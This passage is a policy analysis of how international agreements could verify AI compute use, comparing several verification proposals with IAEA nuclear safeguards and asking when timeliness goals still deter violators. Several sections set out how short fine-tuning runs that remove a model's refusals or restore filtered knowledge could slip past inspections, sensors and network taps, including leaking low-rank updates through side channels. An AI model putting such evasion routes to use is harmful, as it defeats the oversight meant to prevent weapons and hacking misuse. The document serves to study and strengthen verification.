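The recorded cases include only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Some ARTEX attacks were easy to identify because the software put its own name in the traffic it sent, and an attacker who changed that name might not have been counted. Detection also improved once companies knew what to look for, which could explain part of the increase between September and October. CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in publicising them, but the British and American governments describe the same trend.

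The record also excludes models that their owners have not yet used. A state that secretly trained a model for hacking or weapons research and kept it in reserve would cause no incident for the NCSC or the FBI to report. Reports from victims can reveal that attackers have a capable model, but only after it is too late to prevent its creation.

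## What proposed compute verification schemes can and cannot detect

To stop a state from secretly preparing a dangerous model, inspectors would have to detect the work while it was under way in a data centre. Several research groups have designed schemes for this, mostly for large training runs. A modification of existing weights that takes little compute could escape these schemes in two ways.

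A verification scheme might miss a job that is too brief or too small. The earlier fine-tuning example takes 47 minutes on 64 H100s, so an inspector who visits once a month would almost certainly arrive after it had finished. It also uses so little of a large data centre's capacity that it could be smaller than the measurement error or fall below the reporting threshold.

More frequent inspections help detect brief jobs but not small ones, which can be detected only with finer measurements or lower thresholds. If a data centre keeps complete records, inspectors can also discover a three-minute job a year later, although the violator will have had the new weights all that time. Inspectors cannot find a job smaller than the error in the records, however long they look.

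A violator has some choice between using many chips briefly and using fewer chips over a longer period. The fine-tuning example needs 51 chip-hours, which could be 1,024 chips for three minutes or 64 chips for about a minute and a half every day for a month. These options resemble what the IAEA calls abrupt and protracted diversion, and its timeliness goals concern only the abrupt kind.

### Schemes designed for large training runs

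*Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its scope to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for multiple months. At the low end of that range, 2,000 chips running for two months would supply 2.9 million chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for training V3 and over 50,000 times the fine-tuning example. Z.ai's step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 would probably fall outside this scope too, since the earlier rough estimate of 34 days on 1,024 chips comes to about 840,000 chip-hours.

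The scope is deliberately narrow because checking smaller jobs would mean intruding on smaller data centres and even people's own computers. The paper accepts that small-scale use of an advanced model might still be dangerous. It sets no detection time and leaves the frequency of checks to the parties. Monthly checks would be frequent enough to catch a violation lasting several months.

Three of the paper's six kinds of verification rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. These suit large projects, where any of the many contributors might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, but a handful of people can fine-tune an existing model. Power meters and similar sensors are also unlikely to catch small jobs, whose signals could fall within the sensors' margins of error.

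Security features inside the chips could provide the most detailed evidence, because each chip would sign a record of the model, code and data it had used. Current chips are probably not secure enough for this, and replacing four million of them would cost around $120 billion. The paper suggests that such features, or devices that monitor the cables between chips, might control even small-scale use of a model by keeping its weights encrypted so that only approved chips could run it. That could work for a closed model whose weights have never left its developer, but not for weights that anyone can download.

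*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines how inspectors could confirm that known data centres are not carrying out a training run above an agreed size. It focuses on pretraining and leaves post-training for possible later agreements. Inspectors would first exclude facilities that could not support a large run, for instance because they have few AI chips. This makes sense for pretraining, since 64 H100s would take more than eight years to repeat GLM-5's pretraining run. But the same 64 chips are enough to modify GLM-5, so a violator could do that work unobserved in an excluded facility.

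The paper gives a different reason why the exclusion may not be safe. A developer could split a large run among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might also have to monitor relatively small data centres. Even these sites would have almost 80 times as many chips as the fine-tuning example.

One of the paper's more promising ideas is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but an external link that can carry text and is too slow for the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. This would obstruct pretraining without interrupting service to customers, but it would not obstruct the fine-tuning run in the example, which fits inside one group.

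Low-rank adaptation weakens the limit even between groups. With the 10,000-fold reduction reported for GPT-3, an update would be 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes more pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so the rules must cover small data centres too. It also assumes that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. Both assumptions fit the problem of existing weights better than limiting verification to clusters of thousands of chips does.

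However, they think states would need five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about data-centre computation. One version of such verification would need special-purpose devices in data centres and a shared facility, checked by all parties, for analysing confidential evidence. Until such equipment exists, lower thresholds or faster inspections would not help much, because inspectors could not reliably establish what the chips had computed.

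### How compute accounting would tell fine-tuning from inference

In compute accounting, the operator declares the model, data, code, chips and time used for each job. Inspectors then repeat parts of a random sample of jobs on computers they trust. For a training job, they train from one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. For inference, they run the declared model on some of the recorded prompts and compare its answers with the recorded answers. Finally, they use sensors to estimate how much work the chips did and compare it with the declared total.

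An operator that fine-tunes a model but declares the computing time as inference would need prompts and answers that the declared model could reproduce, and generating them also takes computing time. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, operators might avoid this extra computation by declaring the same work twice or by padding a program with steps that the chips never carry out. Inspectors can search for duplicates fairly easily, but padding is harder to find.

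An operator could also leave the fine-tuning out of the declaration. To find the missing chip-hours, inspectors would look for declared jobs that took longer than they should have, or chips that used more power than those jobs required. But inspectors cannot easily infer the amount of computation from power use. Depending on the job and the software, a chip may work at anything from below 1% to about 90% of its peak speed. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, an error of 1% could hide about 140 runs of the fine-tuning example each month.

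Sensors may give some indication of whether chips are being used for training or inference, because training moves much more data between chips. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, classifying jobs from measurements such as power use will probably be difficult when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. Reinforcement learning makes classification harder, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do in inference.

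Sensors also cannot identify which model is running. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed all have the same architecture, so they require the same operations for each token. Inspectors could tell them apart only by repeating some of the computation with the declared weights.

Correctly identifying a workload as training or inference may not reveal a violation, because a violator could openly declare a fine-tuning job but lie about its purpose. Inspectors would then have to examine the training data. They could trace a sample of it to its sources, compare the data's statistical make-up with the operator's description, or use another AI model to review it. Even with these checks, inspectors would struggle to find a small dataset hidden in a large one. For example, 300 million harmful tokens would make up 0.001% of the text in a declared run the size of GLM-5's pretraining.

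### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how two rival states could use taps to check each other's data centres without revealing trade secrets. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. He argues that totals, such as the FLOP used in training, provide too little information, and wants evidence that can identify every pass of data through a model.

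The process has six steps:

1. The two sides enclose a group of chips so that everything entering or leaving passes through a tapped cable. For chips that serve customers, a group might contain a few hundred.
2. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data but that do not reveal it. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
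3. The operator lists what each stretch of traffic was, such as a model's answer to a particular request.
4. At any later date, inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside the data centre.
5. The operator, the inspectors and a third party each provide one of these computers. All three check the data against the hashes and repeat the declared computation.
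6. They then test whether the job was training or inference, whether the model was on an approved list and whether the use was allowed. Only an agreed verdict leaves the enclosure.

If an inference job is honest, rerunning the recorded request on the declared weights should reproduce the recorded answer exactly. This requires the operator to log details that affect rounding, including the chip type, the software and how many requests the model processed together. Traffic from a hidden fine-tuning run could not be reproduced this way. The modified model could also be detected later, when its answers failed to match those of the approved weights. Because two slightly different models may produce the same words, Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of the intermediate numbers inside the model.

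Network taps could therefore confirm that a declared model was running. A failed check would indicate a false declaration or a technical fault, and inspectors would have to investigate further to find out which model had run. The method also does not automatically protect against misuse of an approved model. If the unmodified GLM-5.3 were approved, inspectors would have to read its outputs to discover that someone was using it to attack networks. Cankaya proposes having AI agents read the outputs and acknowledges that this involves judgement.

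Small violations are less of a problem here than in schemes that depend on power meters. If a check always recognises false work, the chance of finding at least one case follows the earlier pass@k formula, with *p* as the share of the work that is false and *k* as the number of checks. For a data centre with 1,000 chips over one month, it gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of detection:

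| Hidden job | Share of the month's capacity | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | 0.007% | about 42,000 |
| RL example, 10 billion tokens | 0.5% | about 550 |
| RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 19% | 14 |

Even 42,000 checks would take only about 20 chip-hours if each repeated a 2,048-token pass with a model the size of GLM-5. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day.

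It is harder to ensure that a hidden job leaves something to sample. A fine-tuning run on 64 chips could take place entirely inside one enclosed group, so the updates between chips would never cross a tap. To see them, inspectors would have to tap the much faster internal cables. Otherwise, they would have to notice the training data going in, the new weights coming out, or a period when the chips appeared to be idle.

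A violator might also try to get data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second but could not eliminate them. Even that may be too much, because at one kilobit per second a 35-megabyte low-rank update could leave the enclosure in a little over three days. If the modified model stayed inside, its output could leave at the same rate, which is about 30 tokens of text per second.

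Network taps may not stop a brief job, because inspectors examine the evidence afterwards. They work mainly by deterrence, since a state that wants to stay in an agreement has to avoid being caught even once. A state that plans to leave as soon as it has the model has much less reason to fear being caught. Cankaya asks his readers what scale of secret work would matter, so the design does not yet have an equivalent of a significant quantity.

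### A draft agreement with a limit on post-training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, goes furthest in dealing with existing weights. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Operators would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance. Every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

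Under the draft, any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so the limit of 10^23 would apply to today's open-weight models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot prevent people from using weights that are already public, but think they can prevent large modifications. The table applies their limits to modifications described earlier:

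| Modification | FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | 7.2 × 10^19 | Allowed without a report |
| RL example, 10 billion tokens | 3.2 × 10^21 | Allowed without a report |
| Undoing data filtering in GLM-5, highest estimate | 2.9 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, rough estimate | 6.8 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | at least 9 × 10^24 | Banned |

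Keeping a run short would do little to protect a violator in a declared facility. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the operator would have to hand over the code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors would monitor chip use continuously, and if they could not determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

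The size threshold is the weaker point. The draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless, but those models were trained from scratch. Applied to GLM-5, 10^22 FLOP is enough for about 42 billion tokens of fine-tuning or 31 billion tokens of RL, three times as much as in the RL example. The draft's definitions also leave unclear whether several successive runs on the same weights count as one. If they do not, a developer could split a large modification into runs that each stay below the limit.

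Unmonitored clusters create another gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years for 10^24, which they regard as impractical. On the same assumptions, the cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days. Reaching it with RL would take more than ten months at the rates in the earlier example.

For some models, memory would limit such a cluster more than speed would. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for gpt-oss-120b. GLM-5 would fit at one byte per weight but not at two. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would not fit even at half a byte per weight unless software kept part of it in slower memory.

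A violator could also ignore the cluster limit. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At their price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 64 chips in the fine-tuning example would cost about $2 million.

Any fixed limit would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft would let the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. Another treaty proposal, described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), has governments review the threshold at least once a year. By the time of an annual review, a developer might need only a third as much compute to reach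 the ability the threshold was meant to prevent.

### Where a short fine-tuning run would escape

The schemes differ in the smallest activity they cover and how soon inspectors would notice it. The last column gives the main reason each scheme might miss the fine-tuning example.

| Scheme | Smallest activity covered | When inspectors would notice | Existing weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
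| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Thousands of chips for several months | At periodic checks, interval not fixed | Small-scale use mostly out of scope | Too small |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | A training run above an agreed size | When checking the records of chip use | Post-training left for later | Too small |
| Harack and colleagues | Work in small as well as large data centres | After years of preparation | Covers development and deployment | No working system yet |
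| Cankaya | A single pass through a model | At any time afterwards, by random checks | Checks models against an approved list | Too brief to stop |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster above 16 H100s | Before or during the run | Bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Too small |

Faster inspections would therefore do little to help most of these schemes catch modifications that need little compute. Under the draft agreement, inspectors are already on site, but the rules permit a short fine-tuning run. Speed matters for medium-sized jobs. The 100-billion-token RL example would need approval under the draft, but 1,024 chips could finish it in 1.6 days. If the operator did not report it, monthly visits would come too late to stop it, but continuous monitoring might stop it in time.

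### The European Union's one-third rule

Regulators applying existing law also have to decide when a modification is large enough to count. Researchers disagree about whether compute thresholds should cover only pretraining or also post-training and use, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The European Commission partly answered this question in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

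If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines replace it with a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission described the rule as indicative and recognised that few modifications would reach the threshold at first.

Most of the modifications described earlier fall far below the line:

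| Modification | Share of original training compute | Compared with the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example on GLM-5 | 0.001% | 32,000 times below |
| RL example on GLM-5, 10 billion tokens | 0.05% | 700 times below |
| O'Brien and colleagues' longest test on a filtered model | 0.06% | 600 times below |
| Restoring virus data to filtered protein models | 0.25–0.42% | 80–130 times below |
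| RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | 9 times below |
| $1 million of chip time spent on gpt-oss-120b | 24% | 1.4 times below |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | about 300% | 9 times above |

The rule would work badly as a threshold for inspections. Its purpose is to assign legal responsibilities, and a high threshold spares small companies that adapt models for ordinary uses. The only modification in the table that crosses it produced a commercial programming assistant, while the experiments in undoing safeguards used at most an eightieth of the compute needed to cross it. Because the threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it also rises as models grow. For GLM-5, a third of the training compute is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 23 times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban post-training altogether.

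## For which threats a timeliness goal on compute still works

Most of the proposed schemes would miss a short fine-tuning run however often inspectors came. A sceptic could go further and argue that a timeliness goal for diverted compute no longer has any purpose:

1. Violators already have capable weights, or can easily get them.
2. They can turn those weights to the forbidden use before inspectors notice.
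3. They then need little more compute to cause harm.
4. Finding a violation helps only if inspectors find it in time to stop it.

If all four premises are true, the sceptic is right. Whether they are true depends on what the agreement forbids and who might break it.

### Whether violators already have what they need

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two targets for AI policy. One is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. The other is the frontier, the best models at any given time, which keep getting more expensive to train.

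Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI ability similarly become more invasive and less effective. Toner therefore considers export controls on chips useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters.

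So the premise that violators already have the weights holds for any ability that a public model has reached. It is wrong for abilities that no model has yet, and partly right for abilities that only unreleased models have, since a violator would have to steal those weights.

How much compute is needed to do harm also depends on the harm. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each in compute, but some harmful projects would need many thousands of chips for weeks.

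### What one inspection a month would catch

Suppose an inspector visits a data centre at one random moment in every 30-day period and sees only the jobs running at that moment. Suppose also that the inspector recognises any forbidden job, which is a generous assumption. The inspector then has a *d*/30 chance of catching a forbidden job that lasts *d* days and falls within one period.

| Job | Duration | One visit every 30 days | One visit every day |
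|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example, 1,024 chips | 3 minutes | 0.007% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning example, 64 chips | 47 minutes | 0.1% | 3% |
| RL example, 1,024 chips | 3.8 hours | 0.5% | 16% |
| RL example, 64 chips | 2.6 days | 9% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, rough estimate for 1,024 chips | 34 days | 89% | 100% |
| Long training run | 90 days | 100% | 100% |

The 34-day run always overlaps at least two periods, and its chance of detection depends on when it starts, so the table gives the average. Any run of 60 days or more contains at least one whole period, so the inspector cannot miss it. The first visit comes 17.5 days after the start on average, and 60 days at the latest. A 90-day run would have at least a month left when the inspector found it.

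Daily visits would be frequent enough to catch the 2.6-day job but not the 47-minute one. A violator with more chips could also finish sooner, which would make them harder to catch. With monthly visits, even a violator who needed 20 attempts at the 47-minute job would have only a 2% chance of being detected.

Stored logs help more than extra visits, because a complete record covers jobs of any length. Inspectors who checked the record at each monthly visit would still learn of the 47-minute job about two and a half weeks late on average, provided they could tell it apart from errors in the record.

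With continuous monitoring, the delay depends on how long people take to investigate an alarm. If they took a day, they could stop the 2.6-day job with more than half of it still to run, but the 47-minute job would already be over. Software could pause suspicious jobs automatically, but this would also interrupt honest customers. A system that screened a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would raise ten false alarms daily.

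Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) report in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the IAEA's advisers recommended at least a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5%. They warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the detectors.

### When late detection still helps

The last premise, that detection is useless once the model exists, overlooks deterrence. Suppose a state values a forbidden model at *G*, expects to lose *S* if other states catch it, and thinks they will do so with probability *p*. If inspectors can stop the work in time, the state gets the model only when they miss it. Cheating then pays if:

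(1 − p) × G > p × S

If inspectors find out only afterwards, the state keeps the model either way, and cheating pays if:

G > p × S

With a 90% chance of detection, early detection deters the state if the penalty is more than about a ninth of the model's value. If detection is late, the penalty must be ten times as large, or more than 1.1 times the model's value.

Late detection can therefore deter a state with a lot to lose, such as one that depends on imported chips or fears that its rivals will abandon their own restraint. It is a poor deterrent against a state that expects the model to give it a decisive advantage, and a worse one against a small criminal group that inspectors could not identify.

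The penalty must also be credible. In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Roberts (2012) found no consensus on how to treat countries that may have broken nuclear agreements, and thought better detection would achieve little without that consensus. Brundage draws a similar lesson from Iran, which was bombed even though most governments broadly agreed on the facts.

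Records also help with attribution. If an unfamiliar model turns up in an attack, logs may show which data centre trained it, so other governments know whom to hold responsible. Defenders can also learn about a new ability from a late discovery, before the violator has used it. All of this assumes the violator used declared chips.

### The IAEA's goal for weapon-grade metal

The IAEA has worked for decades with a timeliness goal that is too long to guarantee prevention. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, the goal is one month, while the conversion time is 7–10 days.

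In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Thomas Cochran (2005) checked the conversion time against the Hiroshima bomb. He worked out from delivery dates that the Los Alamos laboratory must have made the last of the bomb's uranium components in nine days or less. He accepts the IAEA's conversion time of 7–10 days and finds the one-month goal puzzling.

Cochran argues that shortening the goal would not be enough, because even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. In 7–10 days, he says, IAEA staff could not even write a report for their governing board and have it passed to the UN Security Council. He concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a bomb's worth of this material, have enrichment plants, or do reprocessing, even on a small scale.

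Kuperman and colleagues add that physical limits make more frequent checks difficult. Taking stock of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly stocktaking is impractical. Instruments that measure material as it moves through the plant could help, but only if they are accurate enough. At a reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a 1% measurement error, accounting alone could be expected to reveal a loss of plutonium only once it reached about 246 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

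The IAEA has more modest aims for its timeliness goals. An IAEA (1985) booklet describes the detection times behind them as guidelines, which the agency adapts to conditions at each plant and to its resources. It argues that a looser goal is not a failure, because inspectors still have some chance of detecting a diversion that is smaller or faster than the goal specifies.

States also disagree about the purpose of inspections. Jennekens and Lovett, one of them an IAEA official, wrote in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (1989) that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted anything than on deterrence through early detection. A check that comes a few weeks late is still useful for assurance.

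Sources disagree about how often the IAEA has met its goals. Roberts says the agency rarely met them and lacked the resources to do much better, since the material under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010 while the number of inspection days hardly changed. According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the agency fully met the timeliness goals for plutonium and highly enriched uranium at 85% of facilities, apparently in 2000.

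Meeting timeliness goals may not be enough to catch a violation, because inspectors can check every declared site on time while the violation takes place somewhere else. In the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity that Roberts considered, the IAEA appeared to meet its timeliness goals but detected the violation in only one, North Korea.

They also need access, because no timeliness goal can make up for a state that refuses to let inspectors in. According to PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA's last estimate before it lost access was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That is about ten significant quantities. After five months without access, the agency called its verification of this material "long overdue". Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that, a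 year later, the agency still had not been able to return to the bombed sites.

Because timely detection is unreliable, governments and the IAEA use other measures too. Guards and locks protect material from thieves but do little against a state that controls the guards. The IAEA also seals tanks and installs cameras over fuel pools. Kuperman and colleagues find seals and cameras useful but no substitute for good accounting, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes and valves to watch. Cochran's measure, keeping states from holding the material, is the most reliable. Advisers to the US government reached a similar conclusion in 1946. They proposed leaving the most dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation because inspections alone would not provide security.

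This history weakens the argument that a goal longer than the conversion time must be pointless. But the mismatch can be far larger for AI. One month is three to four times the conversion time for plutonium metal, and more than 900 times as long as the 47-minute fine-tuning job. Cochran's remedy is also harder to apply to AI, because nobody can take back published weights.

### Five kinds of threat

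Brundage thinks breakout in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important changes, and months for the most dangerous activities. A single timeliness goal would not suit both. The table sorts threats by what the violator still has to do.

| Threat | Example | Does a timeliness goal on diverted compute help? |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights already have the ability | Hacking with GLM-5.3 | No |
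| Public weights need narrow post-training | Restoring biology knowledge that a developer filtered out | Seldom in time, though records may deter a state |
| A violator steals the best closed weights | Theft by another government | Not against theft or immediate use, but against large further training |
| No existing weights have the ability | A model far beyond today's best | Yes |
| The harm itself needs many chips | A million copies working for weeks | Yes, if the goal also covers running models |

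Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 to attack networks does not have to divert any compute for training, because the public weights already have the needed ability. Running the model takes a few chips, which the attacker can rent or hijack.

Most of the examples of narrow post-training take between a few minutes and a few days on 64 chips. The highest estimate for undoing data filtering in GLM-5 was 13 days. Continuous monitoring could catch a run that long in time, and monthly visits would have about a 43% chance of catching it. But a state that knew the inspection schedule could use more chips to finish within a day, or do the work at a small undeclared site. By contrast, a broad post-training run like the one that produced GLM-5.3 would be hard to finish between visits without using many more chips.

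**Stolen weights.** Theft involves no diverted compute, and removing a stolen model's refusals takes very little compute. A deadline for developers to discover and report thefts would be more useful here than a timeliness goal on compute. In the Google case, discovery took about a year and a half, so meeting a short deadline would require much better internal monitoring. Compute inspectors could still help. Network taps might reveal a stolen model running in a declared data centre, and inspectors might notice if the thief tried to train it well beyond its original ability.

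**New abilities.** A timeliness goal is most useful when the violator has to do a large amount of training. Detection and response together must take less time than the run:

Detection time + response time < C ÷ (n × r)

Here C is the compute the run needs, *n* is the number of chips, and *r* is the FLOP per second that each achieves. For a run the size of GLM-5's pretraining, at the rates assumed earlier, the right-hand side is 6.4 months with 1,024 H100s, 20 days with about 10,000, and two days with about 100,000. A model with new abilities would probably need more compute than GLM-5, and a run a hundred times larger would take 6.4 months even on about 100,000 chips.

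An AI inspectorate would therefore need shorter goals for larger sites, whereas the IAEA sets its goals by the form of the material. The inspectorate would also have to revise its goals often. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that takes 60 days now would take 20 days next year and about a week the year after, on the same chips.

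Stopping the run would not always be enough. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training, so a violator who kept the latest copy could resume training elsewhere. Inspectors would have to secure or destroy those copies as well as switch off the chips.

A timeliness goal on compute can still work for harms that need many chips. Suppose a violator wanted to run a million copies of a model with 40 billion active parameters, each producing 100 tokens per second. Each copy would need 8 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At 10% of its peak speed, one H100 could serve about 12 copies, so the project would need about 81,000 chips. Governments could easily find a site of that size. If the project had to run for weeks to cause harm, inspectors could interrupt it even though modifying the model had taken less than an hour.

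Such a project is hard to tell from ordinary customer use. A violator could also spread the copies over many small sites or other people's computers. The recorded cyberattacks needed far less compute than this, so the category matters mainly for more ambitious projects, such as running a large hidden workforce of AI researchers.

Brundage's "last mile" problem affects most of these cases. He thinks inspectors could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would have a much harder time with the top hundred, let alone the top thousand. They might also miss a company that quietly disabled an important safety feature. A timeliness goal is therefore most credible where both the run and the site are large.

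### Securing, testing and delaying models

Where a goal on compute does not help, governments and developers can try to act before capable weights spread. Toner describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. She is open to each measure as part of a broader plan, but thinks trying to prevent access indefinitely would fail and damage people's freedom.

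Securing weights is the most direct way to prevent theft, and it preserves the time before open-weight models catch up. But developers cannot yet claim to withstand the most determined governments, and security does not prevent the misuse of weights that a developer chooses to publish.

Testing before release, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, is the last chance to change that choice. Such tests can give false reassurance. Japan's institute was nearly misled when three wrong settings made GLM-5.3 look harmless. Tests also cover only the methods available at the time, and Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A government can act on the results only if the developer tests early enough and is willing to wait.

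Delaying a release gives defenders time, particularly if some of them can use the model first. Toner values the existing pattern, in which the strongest models stay private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Her argument supports longer delays for the most dangerous abilities, but one company's delay effectively ends when another publishes a comparable model. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for most organisations to replace insecure software. Delays also hold back people who rely on open models for legitimate work.

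### Adaptation buffers

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a model first has a dangerous ability and when that ability spreads. During that time, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for adaptation. It argues that controlling which systems people build, and how these spread, becomes less feasible as more developers become able to build them, and that such control blocks good uses along with harmful ones. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an ability that has already spread to a given extent.

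For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI models into defensive software before attackers get similar ones, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, her examples include checking orders for custom-made DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She presents these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

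The buffer for hacking is now about four to seven months, judging by the open-weight lag. That may be long enough to fix known software flaws but is far too short to develop a universal flu vaccine. The buffer for biological attacks is probably longer, because an attacker also needs laboratory skills, but nobody has measured it.

Time alone may not be enough. Selected defenders had a head start of more than four months with Claude Mythos Preview, yet the attackers that autumn still got in mostly through old weaknesses. Many organisations had failed to take basic precautions for years, and a few more months of warning would not necessarily have changed that.

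Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, particularly if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control. She sees promise in using features built into chips to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Such verification would target frontier AI, where a timeliness goal on compute is also strongest.

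Compute verification and adaptation can therefore support each other. If an agreement prevented large secret training runs, dangerous abilities would appear later, and defenders would have more time to prepare. To achieve this, inspectors would have to catch the large runs that create these abilities, including those of companies that plan to publish their weights, but not every small modification.

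### The case for open release

Restrictions have drawbacks even when they work. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. It argues that these controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Large training runs have a comparable bottleneck in chips, but copied weights do not.

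Defenders also benefit from open weights, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in. Public weights let Epoch AI and other outside researchers study models without the developer's permission, and they give organisations a tool that no company can withdraw. If governments restricted these models, honest users would probably comply, but some attackers would keep the copies they already had.

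These arguments are strongest for models that add little to what is already public. They are weaker for a release that gives attackers a substantially new ability, because defenders may need months to respond and the developer cannot undo the release. Comparing a model with existing ones is also only a partial guide because, as Wallace and colleagues conceded, small increases add up.
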